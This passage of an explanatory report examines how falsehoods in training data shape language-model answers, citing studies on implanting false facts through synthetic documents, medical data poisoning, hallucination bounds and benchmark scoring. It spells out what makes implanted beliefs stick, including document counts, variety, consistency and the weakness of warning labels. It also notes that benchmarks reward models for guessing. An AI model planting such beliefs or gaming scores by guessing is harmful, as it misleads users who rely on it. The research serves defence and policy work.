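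Krestnikov originally had a simpler explanation, based on compression. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. A model can store correct arithmetic compactly, as a few rules that generate every answer, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. Training should therefore favour truth over random errors, but not over a falsehood that is equally simple. It should also penalise a false system more as the system becomes more complicated, and two experiments seemed to confirm this.

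The first experiment gave each type of problem one or more false rules and chose among them at random. The right answer beat a single wrong one in 47% of comparisons with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But when Krestnikov summed over all the wrong answers, the right answer's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The right answer won more of the single comparisons only because the wrong answers' share was divided among more rules. The other experiment used a single false rule that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the number of constants rose, the right answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% in the 86-million-parameter model, as the theory predicted, but its share against all possible wrong answers fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

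Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim and now treats compression as a motivation for the work, without evidence that it is the mechanism. Predictability fits the results better, but not perfectly. The version with one constant is a consistent false rule, yet the model still favored the correct answer 55.6% of the time. This may be because the rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct.

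A model with 3 billion parameters is small by current standards, and algebra is a convenient subject because a program can check every answer. Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, replacing names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the original a higher probability than the altered version in only 46% to 49% of cases, which agrees with the results in algebra. Random replacements could not be scored properly because there were too many possible errors. In all of these experiments, the researcher knows the right answer. None includes a question on which informed people disagree, where a "coherent error" might be the view of a political party or a school of economists.

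### How a model might come to represent truth

It isn't obvious why a model trained only to predict text would learn which answers are true rather than which are common. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation called the persona hypothesis. Reliable sources tend to resemble one another. A health agency and a good newspaper, for example, write in a similar style and agree on many facts. Conspiracy sites also share features with each other. A model that groups sources in this way can predict text better, and it can then apply what it has learned about a group to topics that a particular source in the group has never covered.

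Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a chatbot-style model from 2023, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. They fine-tuned the model on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. An automated grader judged 39% of the model's answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74% after. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered the share to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement. Because the training examples could not have supplied the facts for the test questions, the researchers infer that fine-tuning on true answers shifted the model towards a truthful persona it already had.

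Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On another set of misconceptions, the figure rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still cut it to 31%. The researchers also found that a simple classifier could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from the model's internal state after it read the question but before it answered. The classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of performance, was about 65%, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

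To test what kind of data lets a model learn the right answer, researchers trained small models from scratch on equations from invented sources. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. When some sources were truthful about nearly everything and others about nearly nothing, a model could give true answers for a truthful source even on an operator it had never seen that source use. When each source was right about different operators, the model gave false answers even for the most truthful source. The data still contained true equations, but there was no group of broadly truthful sources to connect them. If large models learn the same way, a falsehood that appears mainly in otherwise reliable publications would be especially hard for them to detect.

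Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that differences in style aren't necessary. They assume only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than average to add that the Earth is flat. As evidence, they cite a collection of news articles in which people marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is rather indirect, because an article can mention an event to report that it didn't happen.

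Their toy corpus consists of sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices a wrong first attribute can avoid betting on the correct second one. With a large number of possible attributes, the average saving in prediction error is

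H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is one bit per sequence when half of the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even that small incentive was enough to produce a truth signal. With 99% of the training sequences true, a single-layer model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. The truth signal took about 7,500 steps to appear. At that point, a flat boundary could separate the model's internal states for true sequences from those for false ones, which is what "linear" means in the title. The researchers traced this process in a simplified version of the model. The network compares the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. If they match, parts of the two internal vectors cancel, leaving a shorter vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which magnifies what remains and makes the next prediction more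 confident.

A real model, Llama-3-8B, shows signs of something similar. The probability of correctly completing a factual statement was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal state in the direction that separates true from false statements tended to raise that probability again. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that their toy mechanism is probably only one of several that could produce such a signal.

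Two details matter for rules on training data. First, the "true" attribute of a subject in the toy corpus is its most frequent one, so a sufficiently popular falsehood would count as true. Second, when the researchers trained all parts of the model, the truth signal emerged from data that was 99.9% true but not from data that was entirely true, although entirely true data was enough in the simplified version. A model may therefore need to see some falsehood to learn to recognise it. No one has shown this for a large model, and a large model's corpus already contains plenty of fiction and error.

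### What is true and what sounds true

A signal of this kind may not keep determining a model's answers once the model has learned it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) examined four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using checkpoints, or copies saved at many points in pretraining. In its truth test, the model first sees claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", with the correct verdicts. It is then asked about claims whose plausibility doesn't match their truth, such as the surprising fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year and the common misconception that frogs are reptiles.

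During training, models swung back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility rather than improving steadily. This continued even after trillions of tokens, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A related test checks whether a model does a subtraction or just continues a sequence of answers that go up by one. On that test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Larger models did better overall but still swung on harder tasks. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings on the subtraction test but did not remove them.

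Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow habits learned early in training compete with more general methods for the model's limited capacity, and that which prevail depends on the particular texts in each stretch of training. The developers had shuffled the data, so its accuracy should have been about the same throughout, and a change in accuracy can't explain the swings. Two checkpoints from the same training run can therefore differ in how well they separate truth from plausibility, even though any rule about the corpus would apply equally to both.

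## When does a falsehood in the data become a falsehood in the answer?

A model is likely to repeat a falsehood from its training data if many varied but consistent documents assert it, it is plausible, and little other text contradicts it. The falsehood's share of the training data matters much less. In one medical experiment, replacing 0.001% of the training data was enough to make a model's answers more dangerous.

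### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high probability given the training data. The better a model imitates its data, the more such answers it will produce. The paper's 817 questions about popular misconceptions cover 38 categories, including health and law. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about what mirrors are.

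The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. They did better than the smaller ones on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the decline, not the wording. For just over half of the set, Lin and colleagues had discarded every question that GPT-3 consistently got right, so 58% is not a typical score for the models of 2021.

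Newer models soon improved, and much of the gain came from fine-tuning. OpenAI raised GPT-3's score considerably by fine-tuning it on human feedback and examples, while DeepMind's larger model Gopher improved much less. Later scores are harder to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators then released a new version. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models scored about the same on both versions, so the older results are probably valid. However, TurnTrout has since cited research showing that the new version can be gamed too.

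TruthfulQA can't show how much text it takes to teach a model a misconception, because its researchers didn't control what the models were trained on. Other researchers have since planted falsehoods in training data.

### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. Another model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on both. For each claim, the false documents totaled about 20 million tokens and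 cost about $80 to generate.

The claims had four grades of plausibility:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
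- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The researchers also tested whether the model applied a false claim in other tasks, which they call generality, because a model can repeat a claim without having absorbed it. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model trained on this claim to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Fine-tuned models generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, although less reliably when the claims were egregious. The researchers trained only on English documents, but the models gave the same false answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

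To test robustness, the researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The models maintained most of the claims, and some tried to persuade the second model. The egregious claims were less robust. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Giving a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, more room to think made little difference, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

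The third kind of test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements generally classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they contradicted as false, except for the most egregious claims. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probes succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The probes may instead have detected traces of words of surprise, which the generated documents used more often than ordinary web pages do.

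Two other methods did worse. With prompting, the researchers argued persuasively for the claim in the instructions a model reads before a conversation. The model then used the claim in tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. With mechanistic editing, which changes the specific parameters that store a fact, the model sometimes learned one aspect of the claim but rarely a coherent account.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* gives further evidence that models treat a falsehood they read in a prompt differently from one they learned in training. When an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source. The researchers, Sutradhar and Roger, trained the model on documents about thousands of false claims so that it would treat any claim in a special part of the prompt as its own knowledge.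 Even then, the model dropped a claim when challenged more often than models trained on that particular claim.

### What makes a claim stick

Repetition matters, but the variety of documents can matter too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically began giving false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one egregious claim, cutting the number of different documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50% with the same amount of training.

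The variety of the documents affects how widely the model uses the claim. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. Simple paraphrases of one text were enough to make the model repeat the claim when asked directly, but it applied the claim in indirectly related tasks only when the documents were varied.

The researchers' first drafts of the documents were vague, contradicted the false story in places, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Revising them to support the story consistently and directly had a large effect, while making them more realistic had little. A marketing campaign or a state media network can supply many varied documents that agree, and these need not be well written.

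The effect of a claim's source is less clear. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and saw no real difference. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of each in different styles, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them. The model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons, and the correctly spelled version a higher probability than the poorly spelled one in 59.5%. When one fictional newspaper agreed with most other documents and a second one disagreed, the model favoured the first newspaper's claims about people on whom the training data had no other information.

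These results may be compatible. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two versions of each biography appeared equally often, so style could determine which version the model favored, whereas Slocum and colleagues' false documents all agreed. Repetition may also outweigh a good source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference for one source over another, though it tested text in prompts, not training data.

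More plausible falsehoods were easier to implant. Before implanting a claim, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of their tests, this explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims. Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, implanting worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones.

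The remaining factor is competing text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, took models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their training on statements about 52 well-established facts, varying the share of false ones:

| Share of statements that were false | Share of answers that gave the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and up to about 64% |

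When the falsehood made up half of the new statements, the models gave it in less than a third of their answers, perhaps because these facts had appeared in their original training. A model would often keep its old answer through a long stretch of training, then switch abruptly to the false one. Models seldom went through an ambiguous stage in between, since the share of ambiguous answers stayed roughly constant.

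Earlier true text can protect only the facts it covers. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that most knowledge appears infrequently in training corpora, and the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that how well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears. Many pages state that Paris is the capital of France, but a few copies of one mistake could outnumber the pages that give a small-town mayor's birthday. However, frequency does not reliably protect a fact. Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones under the same training schedule.

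### Documents that carry a warning

A model can learn false claims from a document that states its contents are false, even though a careful reader would not. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every generated document saying that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a summary of exactly which parts were wrong. Both warnings weakened the egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A notice calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did no better. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still changed the models' answers.

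An accuracy rule should therefore allow an archive of correctly labeled wartime propaganda leaflets, yet a model trained on it may still learn their claims as fact. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary fact-checks, because Slocum and colleagues' documents followed the warning with a long argument for the false claim, while a good fact-check mostly explains why the claim is wrong.

The form of the warning also seems to matter. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes informal experiments in which models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who rejected the claim, significantly reduced belief in it. Slocum and colleagues prevented belief completely by training a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, then removing the instructions.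 They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective in documents, so the technique would be hard to apply to a web corpus, which consists mostly of documents.

### From a false answer to a false decision

A model may repeat a falsehood without using it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. As a control, they trained copies of the same models in the same way on the true capitals, since any additional training can change a model's performance.

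In direct tests, the models trained on falsehoods gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The models then had to use their knowledge in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one, but the model doesn't see it. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule, which can tolerate one mistake, then picks the city that best fits the answers.

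The game ended on the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training. The table shows four of the eight models.

| Model | Prefers the false capital in direct tests | Game picks the false capital: true training → false training | Game picks the true capital: true training → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
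| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The game's tolerance for mistakes explains only part of the gap. On single questions that put the true and false capitals on opposite sides, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time. The training text may also explain some of the gap. These models learned from short, templated statements. Slocum and colleagues' models, trained on similar paraphrases, learned to repeat a claim without applying it widely.

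The rate of false choices also understates the loss of accuracy. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. Gemma sometimes chose an unrelated city instead, because a mixture of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can point to a third city.

A model could also answer correctly in the direct test and still make the wrong decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still rated the true capital as more likely in 15 of 33 direct-test cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 12 of the 18 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. The false training had apparently shifted probability toward the false capital without making it the more likely answer.

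### The arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. In January 2020, during severe bushfires, Australian police announced legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as the arrest of 183 arsonists in New South Wales. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens of text. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text, then asked every copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

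Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after neutral training. The three training runs on the posts varied, producing 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183, while others reported 133, 18 or 13 arrests. Searching for 183 would therefore have missed more than half of the false answers.

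To find out which part of the posts led the models to repeat the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the arrest claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the wrong number, 183, but the correct legal wording never produced it. The wrong wording did more harm to the models' accounts of the fires, although an automated fact-checker would more easily notice the wrong number.

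Models also repeated the exact false number less often as training went on, but its effect on decisions did not weaken. The researchers asked how many people faced charges for deliberately lighting fires and compared the reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure of 24. Between an early checkpoint and the final one, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, while wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts account for only part of these errors, since models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 wrong. Models trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong.

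### Training on the truth afterwards

Leaving the false statements out of later training did not correct the models' answers. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals for some countries and trained them further on text that left out those countries. The models then gave the false city for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, and the models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons. The game results depended on how the falsehoods had entered the data. Where they had replaced the true statements, accuracy after correction was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models given the same correction without having learned the falsehoods scored 88.4%. The corrected models rarely chose the false capital, but their yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative because they answered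 "true" about half the time whether or not it was right.

Accuracy after correction was 82.7% when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. This suggests that keeping true text in the corpus may matter as much as removing false text. The evidence is limited because it comes from one model with three runs per condition. The corrective training harmed the Llama and Gemma models' game results even when they had never learned a false capital, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of the falsehoods.

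### What a percentage misses

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this problem in medicine in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. They simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training data set, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government health agency. NYU Langone Health, where some of the researchers work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

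Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reported that the corrupted models still performed normally on standard tests. Tian and Rizoiu found much the same on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. One model scored 4.39 points lower after training on false claims about capitals, but the drop after truthful training differed by only 0.31 points. A general test has too few questions about any one planted claim to reveal it.

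Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output instead of its training data. Their method compares medical statements in the output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* describes this as independent verification, and *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that it could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content. The method suits medicine because experts already maintain such databases, but none exists for facts like the birthdays of small-town mayors.

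A rule that requires 99.99% of a corpus to be accurate would still allow ten times the share of misinformation that did harm in this experiment. China's sampling test is much looser and allows 160 of the 4,000 sampled items to fail. If one item in 100,000 were false medical advice, the chance of finding even one in the sample would be about 4%.

A percentage limit on false text also allows more of it as corpora grow. In the 22 trillion tokens used to train the K2-Horizon models, 0.001% is 220 million tokens, or about 440,000 documents of the length that Slocum and colleagues used. Their false claims began to take hold after a few thousand documents, although they added these in fine-tuning, where each document probably has more effect than in pretraining. In 2025, other researchers found that the number of bad documents needed hardly grows with the size of the model, though they tested hidden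 triggers rather than facts.

The same percentage can also be too strict. To meet it, a developer might delete sources like those in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, which contained many mistakes that were independent of one another. This could also remove true statements that outnumbered a falsehood repeated in other sources.

A regulator could measure accuracy claim by claim instead. It might choose a few hundred claims where errors are dangerous, such as drug doses, and have developers estimate how many documents in the corpus support each one, how many contradict it, and whether the contradicting documents agree with each other. This would also show which subjects have so little text in the corpus that a few false pages could determine the model's answer.

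## Would a corpus with no errors stop models from making things up?

A corpus with no errors would not stop models from making things up, because many facts would still be missing from it, and pretraining leads a model to produce something plausible when it hasn't learned the real answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove that this sets a minimum error rate for a base model, which is one that has only been pretrained. Later training can lower the rate by teaching the model to abstain, but most of the tests that developers use reward guessing.

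### Recognising a valid answer and producing one

The proof compares producing valid text with recognising it. If a model gives true statements a higher probability than false ones, anyone can use those probabilities to sort the true from the false. So if the data doesn't contain enough information to sort them, the model will also produce false ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise in four steps:

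1. They divide all plausible texts of some kind into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in the two sets.
2. They assume that the training data is a sample from a larger body of text in which everything is valid.
3. They define a test called "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items come from that same body of text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E.
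4. They use the model's probabilities to take the test. An item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise.

The share of test items that this method gets wrong is err_iiv. The share of errors in the text that the model itself generates is err. For any base model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match real frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the texts the method accepts as valid and those texts' real share of the larger body of text.

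The inequality follows from the two kinds of mistake the method can make. When it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so generates it at least as often as it comes up among the random errors in the test. When the method rejects valid texts that make up a large share of the real text, the model must (give or take δ) put a similar share of its probability on rejected texts. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can be on valid texts, since each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest is on errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

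Suppose the corpus never mentions the birthday of Ilse Maren, the mayor of Karsholm. The model has to complete "Ilse Maren was born on" with one of 365 dates, one valid and 364 errors. With no evidence favoring any date, it gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The method therefore rejects every date, including the valid one, 14 March, and gets half of the test wrong. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

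Step 2 assumes that the training data contains no errors, which is the important assumption for accuracy rules. The theorem shows that the model still makes errors even when the developer has complied perfectly with such a rule. This doesn't justify leaving errors in the data, because Kalai and colleagues expect real corpora, which contain falsehoods, to produce higher error rates than the formula gives.

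Pretraining tends to keep δ small, which matters because a large δ can cancel the rest of the formula and leave the theorem with little force. If a model gives the accepted texts too much total probability, lowering all their probabilities slightly by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the parameters to make such improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

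### Facts that appear once

How often a base model goes wrong depends on how many facts are missing from its corpus, and nobody can count those directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate the number with a method that dates back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a very small corpus contains ten statements of someone's birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give a footballer's, and the other two each give a different mayor's. Two of the ten statements concern people who appear only once, so there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday to come up will be missing from the corpus.

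If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These are mainly birthdays the model never saw. It may have memorised the ones that appeared once, but their number indicates how many it never saw.

The full result for such facts contains two further corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. For birthdays, the term with |E| is 2/364, which subtracts about half a percentage point. The term with N allows for an unlucky sample and can put the minimum error rate well below the round figure of 20%. With a million examples, it subtracts nearly 12 points, leaving a minimum of about 8%. With 100 million, it subtracts 1.5 points, leaving 18%. Kalai and colleagues also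 show that some well-calibrated method achieves an error rate close to sr, so for large N the estimate isn't unduly pessimistic.

This applies to arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from patterns in the data. Spelling follows patterns, and models rarely misspell words, but most dissertation titles can't be predicted that way. When the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, they got three different wrong titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001.

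An accuracy rule does nothing about missing facts, and it could add to them if developers delete the only page that states a fact.

Some errors don't come from false facts in the training data. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, probably in part because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one D. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) trace causes of hallucination to six stages of development, only one of which is collecting and preparing the data.

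### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some writers have concluded that hallucination is inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues disagree. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" will never hallucinate. The theorem allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text. Suppose people who write about mayors' birthdays give a date 80% of the time and admit ignorance 20% of the time. A model that always admits ignorance makes no errors, but its δ, the measure of miscalibration, is 0.8. Pretraining discourages such a model because the model predicts text poorly. Later training has other objectives and can produce one.

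However, abstaining can make a model less useful. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work, which finds that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate some invalid text or fail to cover the full range of valid text. The database program falls into the second category, and its limited coverage means few people would pay for it.

Critics have also objected to the theorem's simplifications, and Kalai and colleagues raise several of these objections themselves. The theorem counts a long biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as a biography that is wrong throughout. It doesn't account for questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, as when someone asks about "phones" and means landlines. It also allows for only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, although a model can hedge, leave out a detail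 or ask for clarification. If a model had learned only that Maren's birthday is in spring, "Some time in spring" would be a useful and truthful answer.

These objections affect how well the formula measures the problem in practice, but they don't rescue the idea that accurate data is enough.

### Why guessing survives later training

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think the standard benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that is only 1% sure of a date scores higher on average by giving it than by abstaining. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but judging by its grading guide, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer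 containing a hallucination.

If two models know the same facts but only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses scores higher on nearly all of these tests. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to prefer it. Adding a few hallucination tests doesn't remove that reason, so Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead.

Under their proposal, each question comes with a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

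p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% sure can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it does better to abstain. The same model should answer under a more lenient threshold:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if the model answers, 60% sure | Better choice |
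|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

School exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties for wrong answers. The main difference here is that the question states the threshold. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers would argue over which penalty is fair. When the question states the threshold, a single model can score best under all of them by adjusting how readily it answers.

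This is an argument about incentives, and it doesn't establish how much models would change if the benchmarks did. Developers can also reward abstention without waiting for leaderboards to change, as the K2 team did in its reinforcement learning. Giving models a search engine reduces hallucination, but when a search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

### True facts that make a model less accurate

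Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to make things up even when every example is true. The best-known evidence is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on correct answers to questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, to test whether it matters if the model could already answer them.

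To find out which facts the model knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts and tested the resulting models on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple equation describes the relationship well:

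accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

When half the facts in a training set are unknown to the model, learning them should lower accuracy by about four percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the original model had answered reliably fell much further, from 95.6% to 55.8% over the same period. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training set.

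The harm appeared mostly late in training, so developers can avoid much of it by stopping early. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. Accuracy didn't determine which examples were useful and which were harmful, because all of them were true. The most useful were facts that the model already got right some of the time. These training sets would all pass under China's GB/T 45652 standard, which has providers check fine-tuning data for incorrect knowledge.

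Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions, but was right on 61.8% of those. Converted to results per 100 test questions, this shows the effect of the scoring rule:

| Training labels for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
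| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 | 36.3 | +13.9 |

Abstention cut the wrong answers by more than half, but the model would still have ranked lower on an ordinary leaderboard. The model also gave nearly seven fewer right answers, so it was abstaining on some questions it could have answered.

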